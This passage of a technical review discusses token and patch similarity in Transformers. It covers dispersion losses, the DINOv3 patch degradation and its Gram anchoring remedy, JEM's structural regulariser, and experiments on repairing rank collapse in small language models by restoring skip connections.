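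A network can also widen the angles between tokens without adding any information. The tokens (10, 1) and (10, −1) are 11 degrees apart. Dividing their first coordinate by ten gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, although the coordinate that distinguishes them is unchanged. Timkey and van Schijndel found that three coordinates produce almost all of the cosine similarity in GPT2's last layer, so much of the dispersion loss's effect could come from shrinking a shared offset. A useful control would subtract the mean token before computing the loss. If the benefit comes from more distinct token content, it should remain after the subtraction.

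After further training, ordinary GPT2 scored 3.6 points below ordinary GPT2-medium, and the dispersion loss closed less than a fifth of this gap. Similarity between tokens may be one reason small models perform worse, but these results leave most of the difference unexplained.

*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) tested a related idea and measured perplexity, which is closer to the training objective than the ten tests are. A loss that pushes vectors apart typically lowered perplexity by 1 to 4 points on Wikipedia text, mostly early in training. The improvement was larger when the training data combined Wikipedia with computer code and the loss rewarded distance between the two:

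d = (1 / |A||B|) · Σ (1 − hᵢ·hⱼ), with i from the Wikipedia vectors A and j from the code vectors B

This version separates different kinds of text, so it counteracts similarity across inputs. It could succeed even if the tokens within each text became more alike.

### Patches that lose their place during long training

For images, the most direct evidence that latent reconstruction does not protect patch tokens comes from Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*. They trained a vision Transformer with 6.7 billion parameters and 40 layers on the loss

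L = L_DINO + L_iBOT + 0.1 · L_KoLeo

L_DINO applies self-distillation to the class token, which represents the whole image. L_iBOT trains the model to reconstruct hidden patches in latent space. L_KoLeo pushes the class tokens of different images apart. The training therefore already combined masked prediction with a loss that discourages similarity, but that loss acted between images rather than between the patches of one image.

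ImageNet classification improved throughout training, but segmentation performance on PASCAL VOC, measured with a linear classifier on the frozen patch tokens, began to decline after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level. Segmentation also declined, though less severely, in a smaller network with about a billion parameters. Dai and colleagues found such declines in all sixteen methods they examined. *SeisDFE* (2026) reports that patch relations deteriorated in a model of seismic data while its training loss kept falling.

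Siméoni and colleagues chose a patch and mapped its cosine similarity to every other patch in the image. After 200,000 training steps, the map was smooth, with high values around the chosen patch and related parts of the image. From 600,000 steps onwards, more and more unrelated patches were highly similar to the chosen patch. Over the same period, the patches became more similar to the class token.

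Extremely long patch vectors can't explain this. The lengths of the patch vectors remained stable, and the network has four register tokens, extra tokens that take over the role patches with very long vectors play in other models. A few coordinates grew very large, with similar values across patches and images. Such coordinates raise the cosine between any two tokens, as they do in GPT-2, but the network's final normalisation shrinks them considerably, and removing them after training hardly affected performance.

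### How far this counts as oversmoothing

The growing likeness to the class token does imply that patches become more alike. Let g be the class token and p₁, p₂, … the patches, all scaled to length 1, and suppose each patch has cosine c with g. Then each patch consists of a part along g and a perpendicular part of length √(1 − c²). If rᵢ is the direction of the perpendicular part, the similarity between two patches is

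pᵢ·pⱼ = c² + (1 − c²) · rᵢ·rⱼ

The first term is the same for all pairs. If the perpendicular directions are unrelated on average, raising c from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the mean similarity between patches from 0.09 to 0.49, which counts as oversmoothing when measured by token similarity.

But a uniform rise in c would not make the maps noisy, because it adds the same amount to every pair's similarity and scales the remainder by the same factor. The patch most similar to a given one stays the most similar. For unrelated patches to rank above related ones, something else has to change. The perpendicular directions may have become less consistent within objects, or patches may have moved towards the class token by different amounts. In the second case, the common term becomes cᵢ·cⱼ. For a chosen patch with c = 0.7, this term is 0.63 for a patch with c = 0.9 and only 0.21 for one with c = 0.3. The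 first would stand out on the map even if it were unrelated to the chosen patch.

The noisy maps could thus result from smoothing that affects some patches more than others, but they don't establish it. They also show a change in the output over training, whereas the theorems on attention describe a change from layer to layer. In the finished model, which was trained further to repair its patch tokens, segmentation improved smoothly from earlier to later layers. Depth estimation, tracking and matching between views peaked around layer 32 of 40, with scores only slightly better than at the last layer. These scores give little sign that the final layers of the repaired model erase differences between patches.

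### Gram anchoring

A loss that pushes all patches apart would be a poor remedy for noisy maps, because it would also separate patches that belong together, such as two parts of the same sky. Siméoni and colleagues instead preserve the pattern of similarities from an earlier stage of training. Let X be the matrix with one row per patch, each scaled to length 1. Entry (i, j) of XXᵀ is then the cosine between patches i and j. This table of similarities is the Gram matrix, and the loss compares the student's table with that of an earlier checkpoint, the Gram teacher:

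L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖² = Σ (cos_S(i, j) − cos_G(i, j))², summed over all i and j

Suppose an image has two patches of sky and one of a bird. In the Gram teacher, the sky patches have similarity 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the bird. In the student, the sky patches still have similarity 0.9 to each other, but their similarity to the bird has risen to 0.6. Each of the two sky-bird pairs appears twice in the table, so the loss is 4 · 0.5² = 1. It falls to zero when the student's sky-bird similarities return to 0.1.

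The Gram loss fixes the angles between an image's patch vectors but leaves the vectors otherwise free. Rotating all the vectors together replaces X with XQ, where QQᵀ is the identity, so the table XQQᵀXᵀ is still XXᵀ. The network can therefore keep improving what its features represent while preserving how the patches relate to one another. The rotation could differ from image to image, so the other losses have to ensure that dogs in two photographs get similar vectors.

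Siméoni and colleagues added the loss after one million training steps, with a weight of 2. Every 10,000 steps, they replaced the Gram teacher with the current averaged copy of the student, at most three times. Performance on dense tasks improved markedly within 10,000 steps of adding the loss. The next table shows results with different Gram teachers. For the last two rows, they gave the teacher images at twice the resolution, then reduced its feature map to the student's size. The depth error is the root mean squared error on indoor scenes.

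| Gram teacher | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K mIoU | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| From step 200,000 | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| From step 200,000, double resolution | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| From step 100,000, double resolution | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |

Matching the earlier similarities raised the segmentation score by 3.3 points, and the higher resolution added another 2.1. Shrinking the larger feature map averages neighbouring features, so part of the improvement comes from a smoother target. Local averaging can help by removing noise, as in the graph experiments of Wu and colleagues. A teacher from step 1,000,000 gave worse results, as one would expect, because its patch relations had already deteriorated.

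The speed of the recovery suggests that the network still held most of the information it needed and had to rearrange it. With Gram anchoring, the iBOT loss fell faster, while the image-level DINO loss hardly changed. Siméoni and colleagues conclude that Gram anchoring and iBOT affect the features in similar ways, and that in ordinary training the DINO loss gradually comes to dominate. iBOT's latent reconstruction seems to have worked against the degradation, but too weakly to prevent it.

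A teacher that changes during training may also contribute to the degradation. When Siméoni and colleagues trained smaller models to match the finished large model, which stayed fixed, they saw no degradation and did not need Gram anchoring. This resembles Xie and Alanwar's finding that fixed latent targets work better than changing ones. But most of these smaller models had 300 million parameters or fewer, and the degradation mainly affects networks above that size, so their size could also explain the result.

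### Gram anchoring in other models

Other tests found smaller or less consistent benefits. In *HERO*, Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter network on microscope images of tissue, using DINO and iBOT for 450,000 steps. They then added Gram anchoring for 20,000 steps, with the checkpoint from step 200,000 as the anchor.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation of cell nuclei, four organs | 0.644 | 0.657 |
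| Segmentation of cell nuclei, colorectal tissue | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| Robustness to differences between hospitals | 0.881 | 0.892 |
| Prediction of gene expression | 0.414 | 0.404 |

Only one of the two segmentation tasks improved, and gene-expression prediction got worse, especially for colon tumours. The second stage also used a much lower learning rate, so the added loss may not account for all of these modest changes. Training for another 20,000 steps at the lower rate without the added loss would have provided a control.

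*CODI* (2026) compared Gram anchoring with the CODI loss, a different self-distillation loss, in a small vision Transformer. Gram anchoring recovered lost performance on dense tasks, but fine-tuning with the CODI loss for the same number of steps gave an mIoU 1.2 points higher. Training with the CODI loss from the start gave an mIoU 2.9 points higher than Gram anchoring, in fewer steps. Preventing the problem worked better than repairing it here, although the two losses differ in more than when they are applied.

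*Consistent View Alignment Improves Foundation Models for 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) matched the Gram matrices of two crops of the same scan instead of using an earlier checkpoint. This improved segmentation consistently in a convolutional network but not in a Transformer. A loss on patch similarities can therefore help a network without attention, so a gain from such a loss does not by itself show that attention had smoothed the tokens. Weng and colleagues found that the effect of Gram anchoring on natural images depended on model size and the choice of anchor.

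### A loss that preserves the structure of earlier layers

In *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning*, Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues (2026) address what they call structural collapse, a failure closer to oversmoothing in which all the patches of an image encode the same content about the whole image. They distinguish this from the increasingly noisy patch relations in DINOv3.

Their method, JEM, has no class token. It trains each patch of a student network to predict which of 4,096 learned categories a teacher assigns to the same patch in another crop. To prevent complete collapse, a second loss keeps each patch's category informative about the input, but this loss can't detect structural collapse. Suppose the training images come in four equally common types, and each of an image's 256 patches encodes only the type. Each patch then carries 2 bits of information. Summing over the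 patches gives 512 bits, but they all carry the same 2 bits.

Measuring this repetition directly is impractical for so many patches, so Seitzer and colleagues use the similarities between patches in earlier layers as a guide. Their structural regulariser is

R = average of [cos(g(rᵢ), g(rⱼ)) − cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)]², over pairs of patches and selected layers

Here rᵢ is the student's final vector for patch i, hᵢ is the teacher's vector for the same patch at an earlier layer, and g is a small learned network, separate for each selected layer. In the 40-layer models, the targets come from layers 10, 20 and 30 and from the patch vectors before the first layer. The regulariser applies to both hidden and visible patches from near the start of training.

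The network g is the main difference from Gram anchoring. If all the final vectors of an image were identical, g would give them identical outputs, which could not match earlier layers in which the patches differ, so the loss penalises exact collapse. But the final vectors may still have a high cosine similarity, since g can enlarge small differences between them. The regulariser requires the last layer to retain information about the earlier relations between patches, but allows its geometry to differ. In effect, it is a reconstruction loss whose target is those relations.

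Seitzer and colleagues measured the average distance of the patches from the mean patch of their image, in a network with about a billion parameters. This is close to d(X), the distance from identical rows. The distance began to fall after 250,000 steps without the regulariser, whereas the patches stayed distinct with it and ADE20K segmentation was 2.7 points better. Like d(X), this measure depends on scale, but the lower segmentation score without the regulariser suggests that the patches lost useful differences.

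In a network with 300 million parameters, removing the regulariser lowered the segmentation score only from 48.1 to 48.0. Seitzer and colleagues conclude that the regulariser matters mainly in larger models. However, they trained the smaller network for just 250,000 steps, the point at which the larger one began to decline, so longer training might have revealed the same problem.

JEM already includes latent reconstruction, since it hides 65% of the patches in most of the student's larger crops and predicts their categories. As in DINOv3, this did not keep the patches distinct in a large network. In the smaller network, removing the loss on visible patches lowered the segmentation score from 48.1 to 28.1, while removing the loss on hidden patches lowered it only to 46.0. Seitzer and colleagues suggest that without a loss of their own, the visible patches' vectors drift away from what is at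 their position in the image.

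## Attempts to repair a network that has already collapsed

Scaled branches, modified attention and losses applied from early in training all act while a network's tokens are still distinct. Repairing a network after its tokens have merged is harder, because training can only change weights that receive a gradient. Siméoni and colleagues used Gram anchoring after a million training steps to restore degraded patch relations, but the patches in their network were still far from identical. Hofmann and Mäder tried to repair networks with complete rank collapse.

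### A collapse made on purpose

They trained small language models to predict the next word. The models had 12 or 24 layers, 9 to 11 million parameters and token vectors of length 128. In every layer, they multiplied the skip path by a number α:

x ← αx + Attention(Norm(x))

x ← αx + FeedForward(Norm(x))

For the first 1,500 steps α was 1, which gives an ordinary pre-LN Transformer. It then fell steadily to 0.02 by step 3,000. In the earlier example of three tokens with a value weight of 1, each layer multiplies the gap relative to the mean by 0.7 when α is 1 and by 0.42/1.02, or about 0.41, when α is 0.02. The second factor is almost the same as the 0.4 for attention alone.

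The tokens collapsed when α reached 0.02 to 0.03. Hofmann and Mäder measured the stable rank of the centred tokens in the last layer, which is about 8 in a healthy network, and counted anything below 1.5 as a collapse. Two of the first ten networks soon recovered by themselves. The other eight stayed collapsed, as did all ten networks in a repeat of the experiment. They saved a copy of each of these 18 collapsed networks and continued training from it for 4,000 steps under various treatments.

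The collapsed networks in the first set had a word loss of 7.55 to 7.63 nats (natural-logarithm units), close to the 7.64 of a model that predicts from word frequencies alone. This is expected when tokens are identical, because the best prediction they can share is the overall word frequencies. Healthy networks had a loss 1.73 to 1.94 nats lower, so they typically gave the right word about six or seven times the probability that the collapsed ones did. None of the 18 networks recovered without treatment.

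### Losses that failed to separate the tokens

Two of the added losses use the same quantity, Q = √(srank − 1). It compares the variation outside the leading direction with the variation along it, so it is 0 at rank one and about 2.6 in the last layer of a healthy network. The losses are

penalty = 1 − Q²/(d − 1)

hinge = max(0, s₀ − Q)

where d is the vector length and s₀ is the healthy value of Q. The slope of the penalty is proportional to Q, so its push fades as the collapse becomes complete. At Q = 0.01 it is 260 times weaker than at Q = 2.6. The slope of the hinge is the same at every Q below s₀. A third loss, the mean squared cosine between tokens, fits neither pattern.

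Hofmann and Mäder applied these losses at every layer and weighted each one so that it initially added 0.1 nats to the training loss. They also tried the penalty and the hinge at four times this strength. They kept α at 0.02 throughout these runs. The gradient sizes below are medians from the first eight networks.

| Added loss | Its gradient, relative to the next-word gradient | Networks that recovered |
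|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.3% | 0 of 18 |
| Penalty, four times as strong | 1.3% | 0 of 18 |
| Hinge | 8.9% | 0 of 18 |
| Hinge, four times as strong | 31% | 0 of 18 |
| Cosine | 6.2% | 0 of 18 |

Recovery here means the rank returned to half its healthy value. The penalty is weak partly because it is divided by d − 1. With these weights, its slope would be roughly nine times smaller than the hinge's even at a healthy rank. But the hinge also failed, so a fading gradient can't fully explain the failures.

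Gradient clipping, which caps the total length of the gradient at each step, might have suppressed the added losses. Hofmann and Mäder therefore exempted the added gradient from clipping and raised the hinge to as much as ten times its original strength. None of these 32 runs recovered either.

### Strong gradients in the wrong layers

A gradient's total size does not show which layers it reaches. Hofmann and Mäder measured gradient size separately for each layer's attention weights (queries, keys and values). The table gives typical values for the 12-layer networks.

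| Source of the gradient | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word loss, healthy network | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Next-word loss, collapsed network | 10⁻⁸ | 0.008 |
| Hinge, collapsed network | 0.34 | 0.0006 |

In the collapsed 12-layer networks, the next-word gradient shrank by an average factor of 3.4 per layer as it passed backwards from the output. Nearly all of the remaining gradient was on the value weights. In 17 of the 18 networks, the gradient on the query and key weights was below 10⁻⁶ in every layer, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. Noci and colleagues had derived this effect for identical tokens at initialisation, and here it appeared in trained networks.

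The optimiser, AdamW, normally compensates for small gradients by dividing each one by its recent size. But if a gradient with norm 10⁻⁶ is spread evenly over a layer's 32,768 query and key weights, each weight's gradient is about 5·10⁻⁹. That is less than the 10⁻⁸ that AdamW usually adds to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, so the compensation would be incomplete.

The hinge's gradient was strongest near the input. At each layer, the hinge can only act on differences between the incoming tokens, and these were almost gone in the later layers. After treatment, the rank was 8 to 9 in the first layer but only 1.6 to 2.7 in the middle one. The hinge had separated the tokens near the input, but the following layers merged them again.

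Hofmann and Mäder conclude that repair depends on whether a gradient reaches the weights that have to change, and that a strong loss cannot make up for a missing gradient. Their evidence is clearer for the next-word loss than for the hinge loss, because they report the hinge loss's gradient for queries, keys and values together, so it is unclear how much of it reached the queries and keys.

### Restoring the skip connection

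Raising α changes no weights, but it gives gradients a direct route back through the network. When Hofmann and Mäder set α to 1, the gradient on the query and key weights grew by a factor of at least about ten million before any further training. In the median layer, it slightly exceeded the healthy level. At that point, the rank had passed the recovery threshold in only four of 18 networks, so most of the recovery came from later training.

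When α instead rose gradually, at the same rate as it had fallen, all 18 networks recovered. The 12-layer networks recovered at α between 0.25 and 1, and the 24-layer networks only at 1. These values are at least 12 times the values at which the tokens had collapsed, a dependence on history that physicists call hysteresis.

A gradual return also takes time, so Hofmann and Mäder tested sudden changes as well. With α at 0.1, where every network had still been healthy on the way down, seven of 18 recovered. At 0.3, 16 of 18 did, and at 0.6 all eight that they tested. Waiting before the change to 0.3 made recovery much less likely:

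| Extra steps in the collapsed state | 12 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 10 |
| 500 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| 1,500 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| 3,000 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

The experiments did not identify what changes during the wait. Attention was almost uniform before and after the wait. The damage is not necessarily permanent, because the gradual return to 1 took 1,500 steps and still rescued every 24-layer network. No experiment tested a full restoration after a longer delay.

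The 42 networks that regained their rank after Hofmann and Mäder raised α still performed worse than a healthy network at the same step. Their final loss was 0.21 to 0.56 nats higher, and the median gap of 0.44 nats corresponds to a perplexity about 55% higher. Some of this gap may reflect the training time lost during the collapse.

The explanation is also somewhat uncertain, because a stronger skip connection has two effects. It helps gradients flow backwards, and it carries each token's own vector forwards, which removes the original cause of the collapse. One could separate these effects by strengthening the skip path only in the backward pass, much as Everett did when testing normalisation.

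### Collapses that heal without treatment

Hofmann and Mäder also collapsed eight healthy 24-layer networks with intact skip connections by multiplying the learning rate by 16 for 200 steps. The rank fell below 1.5 within ten steps, but the gradient on the query and key weights stayed between 1.9·10⁻⁴ and 7.1·10⁻⁴, hundreds of times higher than in nearly all the networks with a weak skip connection. After the learning rate returned to normal, all eight regained their rank without treatment, in 1,110 to 3,540 steps. Their loss remained 0.86 to 1.04 nats above that of copies trained at the normal rate throughout.

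Raising the learning rate 32-fold did not restore any of the eight collapsed networks within 4,000 steps, although the rank was rising in all of them and had reached 2.7 to 3.4 by the end. Longer training might have restored some of them.

A brief collapse is also common early in ordinary training. In 24 of 26 control runs, the rank dipped below 1.5 during the first 160 steps and recovered by step 550. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found a similar collapse in a one-layer Transformer with skip connections that learned to add neighbouring numbers. The average cosine similarity between most output tokens rose to about 0.95, then fell as the model learned where to attend. When they multiplied the attention to the relevant positions by ten from the start, similarity peaked at only about 0.6 and training finished sooner. Weakening this attention prolonged the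 collapse. They changed the attention weights directly, so the intervention didn't depend on a gradient reaching the queries and keys.

If the gradient path determines recovery, measuring it should predict which networks will recover. Hofmann and Mäder based their predictions on the median gradient on the query and key weights across layers, and recorded them before running the tests. When they raised α to 0.1 in the ten repeat networks, a threshold on this gradient correctly predicted whether the network would recover in eight cases, one short of their target. At 0.3, networks with larger gradients recovered faster, as predicted (rank correlation −0.67). But the difference in loss between the collapsed network and a healthy one predicted both outcomes equally well.

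After the learning-rate bursts, the same threshold was right for all eight networks at the 16-fold rate but for only three of eight at the 32-fold rate. The gradient also did not predict how quickly the networks at the 16-fold rate would recover (−0.10), whereas the loss difference did (0.79). A working gradient path may therefore be necessary for recovery, but its measured strength does not reliably predict when recovery will happen.

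Hofmann and Mäder do not claim that added losses can never repair rank collapse. Their networks were tiny, and the only lasting collapse they produced had an artificial cause that remained in place while they applied the losses. Very strong weight decay and unusually large initial weights did not cause collapse when the skip connection was intact.

### Repairing collapsed attention

Hofmann and Mäder report that adding a loss whose gradient does not vanish repaired a different failure, attention-entropy collapse, starting from saved checkpoints. They give no numbers for the repair and refer to a companion paper, listed as submitted.

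*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) describes entropy collapse as a state in which attention stays fixed on a few tokens regardless of the input. Unlike in rank collapse, the token vectors can remain distinct, so changing where a token attends can still change its output. An added loss might therefore still have a usable gradient, but Hofmann and Mäder did not measure the gradient path in that experiment.

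Further gradient training does not always revive collapsed attention heads. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, studied heads in the language model BLOOM-1b7 that attended almost entirely to the first token. Fifteen passes of ordinary training revived none of them. After Schallon gave them new random query, key and value weights and retrained them, the number of heads classed as healthy rose from 242 to 379 out of 384, but perplexity on 12 held-out prompts worsened from 21.5 to 28.8. With web text as the training data, perplexity on similar text improved from 32.4 to 29.3, though some of that gain may come from the additional training. Research on attention sinks suggests that attention to the first token can be useful, so it doesn't necessarily need repair.

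### Preventing collapse without a skip connection

The failed repairs do not mean that a network with a very weak skip connection has to collapse. He, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, removed the skip connections from a standard 36-layer language model, and its training loss stalled at about 7.5. They then set up attention so that, before training, the cosine similarity between tokens i and j was approximately

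exp(−γ|i − j|)

With the default γ of 0.005 for the last layer, tokens 100 positions apart start with a similarity of 0.61. Networks initialized this way matched the loss of a standard Transformer after about five times as many training steps.

Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) narrowed the gap further in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*. They trained 24-layer language models without skip connections by starting from weight matrices that preserve the lengths of vectors, adjusting the attention scores by depth, and using an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole. The models averaged 43.5% on eight reasoning tests, compared with 45.2% for models with skip connections and the same optimiser, and about 35% for guessing. Suitable weights for such networks therefore exist, but Hofmann and Mäder's training could not reach them from a collapsed state.

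Prevention can also take place during training. In *MSign*, Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that the stable rank of weight matrices fell sharply before some language models failed with exploding gradients. Their optimiser periodically makes all of a matrix's nonzero singular values equal while keeping its overall size. For example, singular values of 3, 1 and 1 would each become 1.91, raising the stable rank from 1.2 to 3. This prevented the failures in four models with 5 million to 3 billion parameters. The method acts on the rank of weights rather than tokens, and Ren and colleagues applied it before the failure, so their results are not evidence that a collapsed network can be repaired.

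### What this implies for reconstruction losses

Hofmann and Mäder's networks collapsed while training on next-word prediction, so varied targets alone do not guarantee distinct tokens. They did not test a reconstruction loss, but next-word prediction resembles one in that different positions have different targets. If a pixel reconstruction model collapsed in a similar way, it might predict the same average patch at every hidden position.

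Replacing the next-word loss with a reconstruction loss at the output would probably not repair a collapsed network. When all the tokens entering a layer are identical, the layer's queries and keys get no gradient, whatever the loss is. If small differences remain, the gradient is not exactly zero, and a different loss could in principle work better.

Reconstruction might still prevent a collapse if the loss is present from the start, while the gradient still reaches the queries and keys. One could test this by training the same small networks to predict masked words instead of next words, lowering α in the same way, and checking whether the tokens stay distinct with a weaker skip connection.
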